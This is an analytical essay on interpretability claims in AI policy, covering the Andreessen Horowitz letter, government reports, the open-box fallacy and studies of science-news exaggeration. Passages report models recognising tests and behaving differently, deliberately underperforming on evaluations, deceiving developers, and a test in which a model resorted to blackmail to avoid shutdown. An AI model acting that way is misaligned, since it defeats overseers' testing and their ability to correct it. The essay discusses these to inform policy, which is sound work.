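Stephen Casper criticized the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in *EIS XIII* (2024), and in the exchange over that post he suggested that researchers' own confident statements had contributed to such misconceptions. One reader thought this let Andreessen Horowitz off too lightly, and concluded that the firm was telling governments barefaced lies and hadn't been misled by hype from Anthropic.

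The dates weaken Casper's argument in this case. His example of a misleading statement comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which appeared six months after the letter to Biden. If laboratory publicity misled the firm, it must have been something earlier.

Anthropic's post about engineering and science and an episode of the technology podcast Hard Fork could both have encouraged the claim. The episode covered researchers who were "unlocking that black box". It also discussed a manifesto that Andreessen had just published, so people at his firm may have heard it. Casado's phrase "by the AI industry" also fits research from a company better than research from a university. But Hard Fork described the researchers as working "in hopes of bringing transparency", which did not support telling a president that they had succeeded.

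The firm's other lobbying suggests that it could make false claims without relying on exaggeration by researchers. In 2024, it said that SB 1047 would require developers to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for certain dangerous purposes. Lovely reports that the bill at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. The bill was public, and no researcher had exaggerated its contents. Lovely's article openly attacks the firm, but this comparison rests on the text of the bill.

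Casado and his colleagues may not have lied about interpretability, since a lie requires knowing that the statement is false. They may have misunderstood a news story, confused access to a model's code with understanding its behaviour, or written what their argument needed without checking it. Carmack's admission shows that at least one signatory was simply careless. Carelessness is a poor excuse for the firm, which invests in AI and could have asked any interpretability researcher before writing to three sets of lawmakers and officials.

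Casper's advice that researchers should write more defensively is still sensible. Clearer warnings probably wouldn't have stopped someone who cited no research and may not have read any, but they would have made the claim easier for a senator's staff to check. The need for better warnings doesn't make laboratories responsible for a sentence that contradicts what they had published. It's unclear whether their publicity played any part in it, and Casado could help to answer this by saying which "recent advances" he had in mind.

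## How governments treat interpretability claims, and what exaggeration costs

Casado told lawmakers in 2023 that the black box problem was solved. The main official documents on AI since then treat it as unsolved, and none of those discussed here is known to make a legal duty depend on interpretability tools. Exaggerating progress could still do harm in other ways, though some critics think governments should worry more about companies exaggerating how unknowable their own products are.

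### What the official documents say

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official assessment of interpretability. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers treat interpretability tools as immature. They say techniques for explaining a model's outputs "remain unreliable", rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Monitors that read a model's internal computations can detect deception efficiently, but they lack robustness.

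Bengio and colleagues also describe a proof of concept in which interpretability tools helped evaluators find harmful behaviour, but they add that these methods are uncommon and that nobody has shown they can compete with other ways of evaluating a model. Almost all developers of leading models use adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, but they have made little use of interpretability in their products.

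Regulators in mature safety-critical industries often require products to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but nobody can yet give such a number for an AI model's chance of avoiding a particular harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, the lack of explanations for AI models' behavior makes it harder to design oversight, set testing standards and decide who is liable. Their assessment makes no policy recommendations, so it creates no duties.

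The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, called it unclear whether interpretability would be "useful enough to substantially inform model training and testing", and its verdict had changed little by the February 2026 edition. That edition came out before Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders and the J-lens. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later survey that covers the J-lens, still finds it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and was a senior adviser on the survey, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

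The American government treats interpretability as promising research. One section of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", which implies that the breakthroughs are still to come. According to *AI Action Plan*, an online encyclopedia article, the plan tells DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on these subjects. The plan doesn't oblige developers to interpret their models, since its contents are "nonbinding policy goals", as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery puts it in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. It also applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

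Readers disagreed about how much weight the plan gives interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wrote in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* that investment in interpretability, control and robustness was "at the heart" of it. *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the think tank AEI, listed interpretability among the gaps the plan overlooks. Both readings have some support, because the plan funds the research but sets no requirements for companies that release models before the research is finished.

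California and the European Union have put more emphasis on disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, recommends transparency, reports of harmful events, and regulatory thresholds that adapt over time, according to a summary in National Law Review, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. Bengio and colleagues summarise its provisions for the most advanced models, which cover evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. Neither summary mentions interpretability, and a company could do most of what they describe without being able to explain its model.

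In January 2026, Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that current models are "brittle black boxes that we do not fully understand". (The transcript for the inquiry, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, gives the year as 2025, but the weekday it gives fits only 2026.) LawZero has an interest in describing other systems this way because it is developing an alternative kind of AI. But Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, said that system designers had also told the inquiry they often couldn't explain a particular outcome. Serban wanted independent auditors to be able to examine the model, its training data and the developers' internal processes, but he didn't ask for a duty to use interpretability tools.

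### Rules that look unnecessary

Exaggerated interpretability claims could lead a government to drop a rule because it believes companies already understand their models. If legislators thought anyone could look inside a model and find its flaws, they might see little need for mandatory testing or incident reports.

The best evidence is the Andreessen Horowitz case, in which a firm used this argument, but the case doesn't show that any government accepted it. The documents above suggest that governments didn't. This harm is therefore a plausible risk supported by one anecdote.

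A more modest exaggeration, that the problem is unsolved but will be solved soon, could be harder to spot. A government that believed it might put off other safeguards until the tools are ready. Amodei wants disclosure rules now, but a reader who remembers only his 2027 goal could conclude that other safeguards can wait.

Policy writing sometimes keeps researchers' caveats. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review that counted 19 company papers on interpretability, explains how powerful interpretability tools could inform decisions about releasing a model. It then reports that Templeton and colleagues had shown only that their approach was plausibly useful.

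### Approval that rests on an untested tool

A company or a regulator might also approve a model because a tool found nothing wrong with it, without knowing how often the tool misses faults. Anthropic already uses interpretability in its audits before release, but nobody has established error rates for these tools on real flaws. Barez and colleagues list "false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of the research.

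Finding out the error rate takes many trials. If a tool misses a share $m$ of flaws, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent planted flaws is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this chance to 5%, a common cut-off in statistics, gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A tool that caught one example of each of the 14 hidden behaviours in AuditBench could still miss up to 19% of similar flaws. To bring this limit down to 1%, it would need 299 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

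Government purchasing could create the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has argued that the US government should favour interpretable AI when buying systems, especially for high-stakes uses. This could encourage useful research, but officials would have to decide what counts as interpretable, and a seller could offer a dictionary of labelled features without showing that it helps anyone find faults. The federation also proposed that interpretability researchers and AI companies work with the government to test critical systems, which could provide some evidence of whether such tools help.

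In evidence to Parliament, Serban suggested that if an AI system rejects a job applicant, the company could show the applicant the reasoning the model wrote out. He added that this reason "may or may not be accurate". If it is inaccurate, the applicant might waste time challenging it, or accept a fair-sounding reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The company would have to show Serban's caveat next to the explanation.

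None of these sources describes a harmful model released because an interpretability tool had cleared it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) collects the closest evidence, which comes from other uses of AI. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they observed certain cautions. Two years after the ruling, researchers found that COMPAS predicted no better than a model with two inputs or the pooled guesses of ordinary people.

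Regulators also don't always arrange to check for errors after approval. In a 2024 review of 692 AI-based medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, the documents for only 62 (9%) included a forward-looking study of how the device performed in use. If officials approved AI models based on scans of their internals and followed up this rarely, they could rely on a poor scan for years.

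### Disappointment that discredits other warnings

The same companies often publish both hopeful interpretability results and warnings about deceptive AI. If an "MRI for AI" fails to appear, people may doubt the warnings as well, because people often judge a claim by its source. This would be a mistake, since failing to build a detector doesn't make the danger smaller.

The evidence that exaggeration reduces trust is only anecdotal. Casper, an expert, suspected a company of "safety washing" and lost some trust in it because of its publicity. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025), an article for Tech Policy Press, treats Anthropic's report that Claude would blackmail an engineer as part of the AI industry's "myth-making". But neither Casper nor Salvaggio had lost trust because a prediction about interpretability failed.

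Kay Firth-Butterfield, a consultant on responsible AI, told the British committee that there had been "a great loss of trust in AI" in richer countries. She gave no figures and was talking about trust in AI in general rather than in the people who warn about it. None of the official documents or surveys above reports a measurement of lost credibility. Researchers could measure it by tracking trust in safety warnings before and after a well-publicised failure, both among people who had heard about the failure and among people who hadn't.

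Google DeepMind's team announced disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, but this had no obvious effect on policy. Four months later, the American plan included interpretability among its research priorities. This is weak evidence that setbacks don't affect policy, since the plan's drafters may not have known about the results, and specialists probably saw them as an ordinary scientific correction. Missing a goal that a chief executive had publicly announced could do more damage.

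### The open-box fallacy

In a May 2026 position paper, Konrad and colleagues reject the demand that evidence about a model's internal mechanisms determine whether anyone may deploy it at all, which they call the open-box fallacy. They accept the more modest open-box principle, that such evidence can help people deploy the model more safely.

They argue that explaining how a system works is a different task from authorising its use. People who can independently check a system's outputs may not need to know its mechanism. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to justify using the system if nobody monitors it, answers for its mistakes or has the power to withdraw it.

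Konrad and colleagues argue that permission should cover one particular use rather than the model as a whole, partly because a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In a field experiment, AI made consultants better and faster at many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

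They also point out that society has long relied on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how she thinks because it can rely on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, legal liability and the possibility of removing her licence.

Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for high-stakes uses of AI. The permission must cover a defined domain, someone must be able to check the outputs, and someone must monitor the system after release. There must also be a named person or organisation who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

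$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5, v_6)$$

A hospital system that met every condition except monitoring would have an average score of 0.83 but a minimum of 0, so the hospital couldn't use it. The rule stops a developer from making up for missing monitoring with an excellent explanation of the model. A score of 1 allows an institution to consider the system but doesn't oblige it to approve the system.

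Konrad and colleagues also give what they call illustrative ratings of how well existing rules in several fields meet the six conditions. They rate American medicine high on defined domains, checks and accountability but low on monitoring. They rate criminal justice low on four of the six.

Their main statistic supports their case less than they suggest. They cite a study of one clinical setting that found a 53-point gap between detecting hazard information in a model's activations and the model's own output. They fairly conclude that understanding doesn't guarantee control. But the gap is also an argument for internal monitoring, because if the activations contained warnings that the model left out of its answers, a monitor that read the activations might have caught some of the omissions.

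It is also unclear who commits the fallacy. Konrad and colleagues write that people often treat AI as unsafe to authorise until its internals can be explained, but they name no regulator that makes such an explanation the deciding condition. By their own account, the EU AI Act relies on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Even Amodei currently opposes a legal duty to scan models. The paper is therefore more useful as a warning about future rules than as a criticism of current ones.

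### When good behaviour can mislead

The surgeon comparison works only if people can trust what they observe. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, then behave differently in real use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that behaviour which undermines human control is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Barez and colleagues argue that common behavioural safeguards, such as red-teaming and training on human feedback, are not robust against a model that deceives its developers.

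Konrad and colleagues cite some of the evidence for this themselves. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Other research they cite shows that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

Such a model could pass every behavioural check before release. Monitoring might reveal the problem later, but by then the model could have caused irreversible harm. Evidence from inside the model could be the only timely warning. The fault could also affect more people than a dangerous surgeon would, because thousands of organisations may use the same model.

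Konrad and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that inspecting the mechanism is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, and that it is necessary wherever it provides the only reliable signal. But none of their six conditions requires evidence about the mechanism, although such evidence could count towards the condition on checking outputs. If they take their concession seriously, they should require such evidence for the most capable models.

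Sharkey and colleagues listed reliably detecting a model that is deliberately underperforming as an open problem for interpretability, so a tool for this may not exist yet, even though it is needed. If a regulator demanded a scan showing no sign of deliberate underperformance today, nobody would know how to interpret the result.

A sensible compromise would be to treat warnings from these tools differently from clean results. If a tool suggests that a model is hiding something, the developer should investigate before release and try to confirm the suspicion by other means, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. If the tool finds nothing, the developer shouldn't relax any other safeguard. This would use the evidence where it is strongest, without treating a clean result as permission to release the model. But it could also discourage companies from using the tools, since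 the results could only count against them, so a regulator might have to require them to report which tools they used.

### Whether companies exaggerate how little they know

Salvaggio thinks that talk of black boxes makes AI seem more mysterious than it is and helps companies sell it. He quotes an Axios report on the blackmail test that called the inner workings of such models "a black box". The researchers left the model only two options, blackmail or shutdown, and it produced blackmail in 84% of its responses. Salvaggio sees no mystery in this result and writes that the model simply followed statistical patterns that the prompt had set up.

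He also distinguishes interpretability from transparency. A company may not know what each neuron does, but it knows what data it chose, what hidden instructions it gives the model and how it judges the model's answers. Outsiders don't know these things because the company hasn't told them, which he calls "just a policy decision".

Alondra Nelson, a social scientist, made a similar argument at a conference in 2026, according to the forum post *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*. She reportedly said that companies seem to blur the line between what nobody can know and what they know but withhold, such as unpublished research and internal test results. The post gives no evidence that they do this intentionally.

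Asking who could answer various questions about a model shows that much of this criticism is correct. The middle column below follows from the account by Bengio and colleagues.

| Question | Who can answer it now | What a government could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the developer use for training? | The developer | Disclosure, or access for auditors |
| What problems did internal tests find? | The developer | Disclosure |
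| How often does the model fail a particular test? | Anyone with enough access to the model | Independent testing |
| Why did the model give this answer? | Often nobody; sometimes researchers, in part | Research |
| Will it avoid a given harm in untested situations? | Nobody, with any measured confidence | Limits on use, monitoring and research |

A company that answers the first two questions by talking about black boxes is avoiding the subject. It may have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting its intellectual property or the security of its model, but it should state them. The withheld information can also matter for safety. When an early Claude model answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic confirmed the cause by searching the model's training data, which no outsider could have done.

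Salvaggio goes too far, though, when he writes that "we know how LLMs work" because they associate words in a mathematical space. That describes the general type of system, but the fourth question is about a particular answer. His claim that a model's text mostly contains whatever was most common in its training data also explains too little. The small model that learned to do clock arithmetic with a Fourier method was trained only on sums and their answers, and researchers had to look inside it to find the method.

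The blackmail test shows that the prompt doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour. When researchers kept the prompt the same but suppressed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, it attempted blackmail more often. Nobody could have learned from the prompt alone that this suspicion affected what the model did. The result also partly supports Salvaggio, because it shows that the artificial setting influenced the model's behaviour.

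Companies may not escape accountability by admitting ignorance. The AEI article quotes an Anthropic blog post about black boxes to argue that the federal government may need to do more, and the British inquiry responded to similar admissions by asking who should be liable. But Bengio and colleagues note that people who are harmed may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, so opacity could still protect a company in court.

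Lawmakers can reduce that protection without waiting for better tools. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. According to Konrad and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 document, which it later withdrew, that this requirement also applied to decisions by black-box algorithms. On that reading, a lender is responsible for choosing an algorithm whose refusals it can't explain.

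## Experiments on exaggeration and caution in science news

Arguments about how to publicise interpretability depend on guesses about how people will respond. Casper thought that researchers should write more defensively, which assumes that their caution would reach the public. A company might fear that caution would lose the public's attention. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on health news, and have also tested whether mentioning the brain makes a poor explanation more convincing. Only one of the experiments below is about AI, so the results may not all apply to interpretability.

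### Where exaggeration begins

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 on health-related research. They compared each release with the peer-reviewed paper behind it and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from correlations, and stronger conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations.

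| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News that had it, if the release did | News that had it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers also express these gaps as odds ratios. For causal claims, the calculation is roughly

$$\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.18/0.82} \approx \frac{4.3}{0.22} \approx 20$$

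Exaggerated news was 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% against 18%), not 20 times as common.

Much of the exaggeration was therefore in the release before any journalist wrote a story. Universities rarely send out a release without the scientists' approval, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mainly responsible.

The association doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because nobody assigned exaggeration to releases at random. A press officer and a journalist might each read about a promising drug in mice and independently conclude that it would work in humans. Sumner and colleagues think the releases probably did influence the news, since other research shows that journalists rely on them heavily.

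Exaggeration didn't clearly help the universities get news coverage. For causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, against 50% of the others. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 9 percentage points in favour of restraint to 22 in favour of exaggeration, so a real benefit is still possible.

The main finding probably applies fairly well to interpretability, where journalists also work from a post published by the researchers' employer. When Anthropic's post on "tracing the thoughts" left out how often the method gave satisfying insight, neither Fortune nor Time supplied the figure. The way of measuring exaggeration applies less well, because Sumner and colleagues compared claims with peer-reviewed papers, whereas many interpretability papers haven't been peer reviewed and some contain the strong wording themselves. The last column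 of the table also shows that careful releases don't prevent all exaggeration. Time's phrase "in perfect HD" had no counterpart in Anthropic's post.

### A randomised trial of press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested experimentally whether the wording of press releases affects news coverage. They suggested changes to 312 releases from nine British press offices before the offices sent them out, choosing at random which changes to suggest for each release. One suggestion was to match the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that an experiment could support "wine increases cancer risk" but a correlation only "wine may increase cancer risk". The other was to add a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of synonym.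 The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

They analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared the groups as randomised, even if a press office ignored the suggestion. The as-treated analysis compared releases by their published text. This gave a clearer contrast but lost the benefit of randomisation, so it is open to the same doubts as the 2014 study.

In the as-treated analysis, news headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the press release's headline did, and in 32% when it didn't. The difference was much smaller in the randomised comparison, at 56% against 52%.

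The gap between the two analyses has a simple explanation. Many press offices were already writing cautiously, and others rejected the suggestions, so the randomised groups ended up with similar releases. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares of releases with the desired wording in the groups with and without suggestions, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the shares of news with that wording after releases that did and didn't have it, the randomised difference should be about

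$$(a_1 - a_0)(r_1 - r_0)$$

if the whole as-treated difference is causal. The figures from Adams and colleagues give the following rough predictions.

| Wording | Releases with it (suggested / not suggested) | News with it (release had it / didn't) | Predicted difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 76% / 70% | 60% / 32% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 91% / 82% | 67% / 39% | 3 points | 2 points |
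| Statement about cause and effect | 40% / 17% | 20% / under 1% | 4 to 5 points | 5 points |

The small randomised differences are thus about what one would expect if wording in releases carries over into news. But they are weak evidence, because only the difference for headlines was statistically significant, and it came entirely from releases that got both suggestions. For those releases, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% for releases that got only the first suggestion and 52% for the control group.

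Caution did not detectably reduce news coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence. When they suggested the added statements, 53% of releases got into the news, compared with 56% when they did not. In the as-treated comparison, 66% of releases with such a statement got into the news, compared with 52% of those without, but press offices may have been more willing to add one to a strong story.

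The trial's distinction between correlation and experiment has a close equivalent in interpretability, where finding that a feature is active on certain texts is a correlation and steering it is an experiment. A laboratory could reserve "controls" or "causes" for steering results. Adams and colleagues suspect that journalists respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than to the study's design. If so, other kinds of caution should also carry over into news stories, though they say this remains to be confirmed.

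### What caveats do to readers

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found suitable caveats in only 62 of 428 press releases from universities and journals. Writers may leave caveats out because they expect readers to find them useless or boring.

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested whether caveats convey caution and whether they make stories less interesting. In their first experiment, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories had no caveat, some ended by saying that more research was needed, and some also gave a specific reason. One group rated the researchers' confidence from 0 to 100, and the other rated how interesting the story was.

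The general caveat lowered the perceived confidence by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Neither changed interest by as much as half a point. To check that this wasn't just a failure to detect an effect, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is an effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{there is no effect})}$$

The Bayes factors were 0.11 and 0.12, where 1 would favour neither possibility, so the data were more than eight times as likely if caveats had no effect on interest as if they had one. In a follow-up, stories with caveats were also about as easy to understand as those without. In another experiment, the caveat again made almost no difference to interest, but a more appealing topic raised it by 10 points, which showed that the interest question could pick up differences.

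Bott and colleagues also tested sentences that began like a caveat ("One caveat to the findings...") but continued with an irrelevant fact about brain activity. These sentences still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points. The researchers take this as a reason to include a caveat even if few readers will understand it, but it also means that a company can sound modest without telling readers anything useful about its result.

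The experiments also measured what readers thought of the researchers, which matters less here than what they believed about the findings. A reader can notice that a scientist sounds cautious and still believe that the scientist has read an AI's thoughts. Participants also had to click through the whole story to reach the caveat at the end, whereas ordinary readers can stop early. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, an interview study, press officers cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared, although journalists have often said that people are unlikely to read a whole article.

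In the last experiment, 29 postgraduate journalism students sat in a mock newsroom and decided which of 16 health releases (plus four fillers) deserved a story. Neither caveats nor cautious headlines changed their choices. A few students gave a caveat as a reason for rejecting a release, but they mentioned audience size, novelty and the appeal of the topic far more often. Students may judge differently from working editors. Bott and colleagues also mention a correlational study by Schat and colleagues, which found that releases with caveats got slightly less coverage.

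The reassuring results from newsrooms may not hold on social media. In a field study of over two million posts about scientific findings, people shared the more uncertain posts less often, and an experiment gave a similar result. Laboratories announce much of their work in such posts, and these are the announcements that most people see.

### Brain language and brain images

Amodei's phrase "MRI for AI" draws on the prestige of brain science, and people often say that brain science makes any argument more persuasive. This belief combines two different effects, one from words about the brain and one from pictures of it, and the evidence is much better for the effect of words.

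In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena with either a good explanation, which named a mechanism, or a bad one, which merely restated the phenomenon. Half of the explanations also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. The researchers tested three groups, the first made up of 81 novices. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) summarises the finding that people without advanced training prefer explanations that include neuroscience, even when it is irrelevant.

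In the same year, McCabe and Castel reported that college students rated the scientific reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles included a brain image than when they included a bar chart or no image. The three experiments had almost 400 participants in total, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

Michael, Newman and colleagues tried and failed to build on this result in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. When they combined their data with the original, the image had little or no influence. Farah and Hook reviewed this literature in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and likewise found little empirical support for the idea that brain images are unduly persuasive. They also argued that an image can convey real information, in which case readers who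 find it persuasive aren't making a mistake.

Michael's team also replicated the wording effect, according to BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013). This suggests that the images may have failed to make the articles more persuasive because the articles already contained persuasive brain language. An experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, described in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, fits this idea. Irrelevant neuroscience text raised people's ratings of an explanation, and adding an image didn't raise them further.

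None of these experiments used explanations of AI, but those can be circular too. Suppose someone says a chatbot refused a request because its "refusal feature" was active. If researchers chose that label because the feature is active when the model refuses, the explanation is as circular as the bad ones Weisberg and colleagues wrote. It becomes a real explanation once someone suppresses the feature and the model stops refusing. A general reader may find both versions equally satisfying, because they use the same technical term. According to the 2018 paper, people also tend to prefer explanations that are longer or that attach an empty label to the phenomenon.

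If the results do transfer, the words "brain scan" in a post deserve more scrutiny than a colourful diagram of features.

### Whether uncertainty costs trust

A laboratory may worry that admitting uncertainty will make it look unreliable. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) examined whether it does, using four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. They expressed uncertainty in words or as a numerical range, in short news-like texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. People's existing views affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. This matters for AI because many readers already have strong opinions about it.

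Some of the same researchers later ran a survey experiment on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

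Averages can hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

These studies concern uncertainty expressed as a range around a number, such as "between 20% and 30%". Anthropic's figure of 26% for Claude's awareness of being tested is uncertain mainly because it depends on an arbitrary counting rule. Giving a range of 24% to 28% would look careful but wouldn't reflect that uncertainty.

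### Describing AI as if it thinks

Critics of phrases such as "Claude's thoughts" usually assume that the words change what the public believes about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The articles either described the system in human terms or had those phrases rewritten with the content kept the same. For example, the researchers replaced a statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" with a reference to "the mechanisms behind them".

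Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm caused by AI, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI will match human teachers. One weak result among 13 outcomes isn't surprising. Hou and colleagues cite two recent studies of AI products that also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording.

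A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they took a much dimmer view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 and 37, so a single reading session can evidently change some opinions. The result on safety testing is less solid than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, and this group had no comparison group. (The comparison of wordings largely avoids this problem, since both versions used the same questions.)

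Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style. That is a fair reading, and it should make critics less certain that a phrase such as "tracing the thoughts" distorts public opinion by itself. But the experiment doesn't show that all mental language is harmless, because both versions of the articles made the same claims, whereas a phrase such as "Claude panicked" adds a new one. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether AI has thoughts or feelings, or whether scientists can read them. They acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of exposure, which a single session can't show.

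### Writing a post about a new method

Suppose a laboratory builds a tool for explaining a model's mistakes and tries it on 100 mistakes by one model. In 30 cases, the laboratory finds a cause and confirms it by steering the model. The headline "We can now see why AI makes mistakes" would be exciting but wrong. "New tool finds the cause of 30 out of 100 mistakes by an AI model" would be accurate and about as easy to understand.

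The second headline includes the limit in the claim. In the press-release trial, when a release had a separate statement about cause and effect, only 20% of news items carried one, but when a release worded its main claim properly, 67% of news items did too. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a limit is more likely to reach the news from the headline or first sentence than from a section on limitations. Putting the limit in the headline also helps on social media, where people may see nothing else, although a headline with a precise number could be shared less than one with a bolder promise.

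The post should still include specific caveats. It should say that the tool failed on 70 mistakes, that the laboratory tried it on only one model, and that the laboratory hasn't compared it with simply asking the model what went wrong. "More research is needed" would make the researchers sound less confident without giving readers any of this information. If the figure of 30 depends on a judgement about what counts as a cause, the post should explain the rule beside the number.

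The writer could delete each technical or brain-related term and see whether the explanation loses anything. "The model made the mistake because its error circuit fired" would lose nothing, but "When we suppressed the features for dates, the model got the sum right" would lose its evidence. Human terms such as "planned" or "noticed" are acceptable where the experiments support what they imply, and the study by Hou and colleagues gives little reason to remove them all out of concern about their immediate effect on opinion.

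The laboratory could also test the post before publishing it. It could show each of two drafts to a different random group of readers and ask how often the tool works, on how many models, and whether it can tell if a model is safe. If 50% of readers answered correctly after one draft and 60% after the other, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be about

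$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 384$$

Two groups of this size would together include fewer people than Hou and colleagues recruited. Such a test would measure whether readers understood the result, which the experiments on confidence, interest and trust did not.
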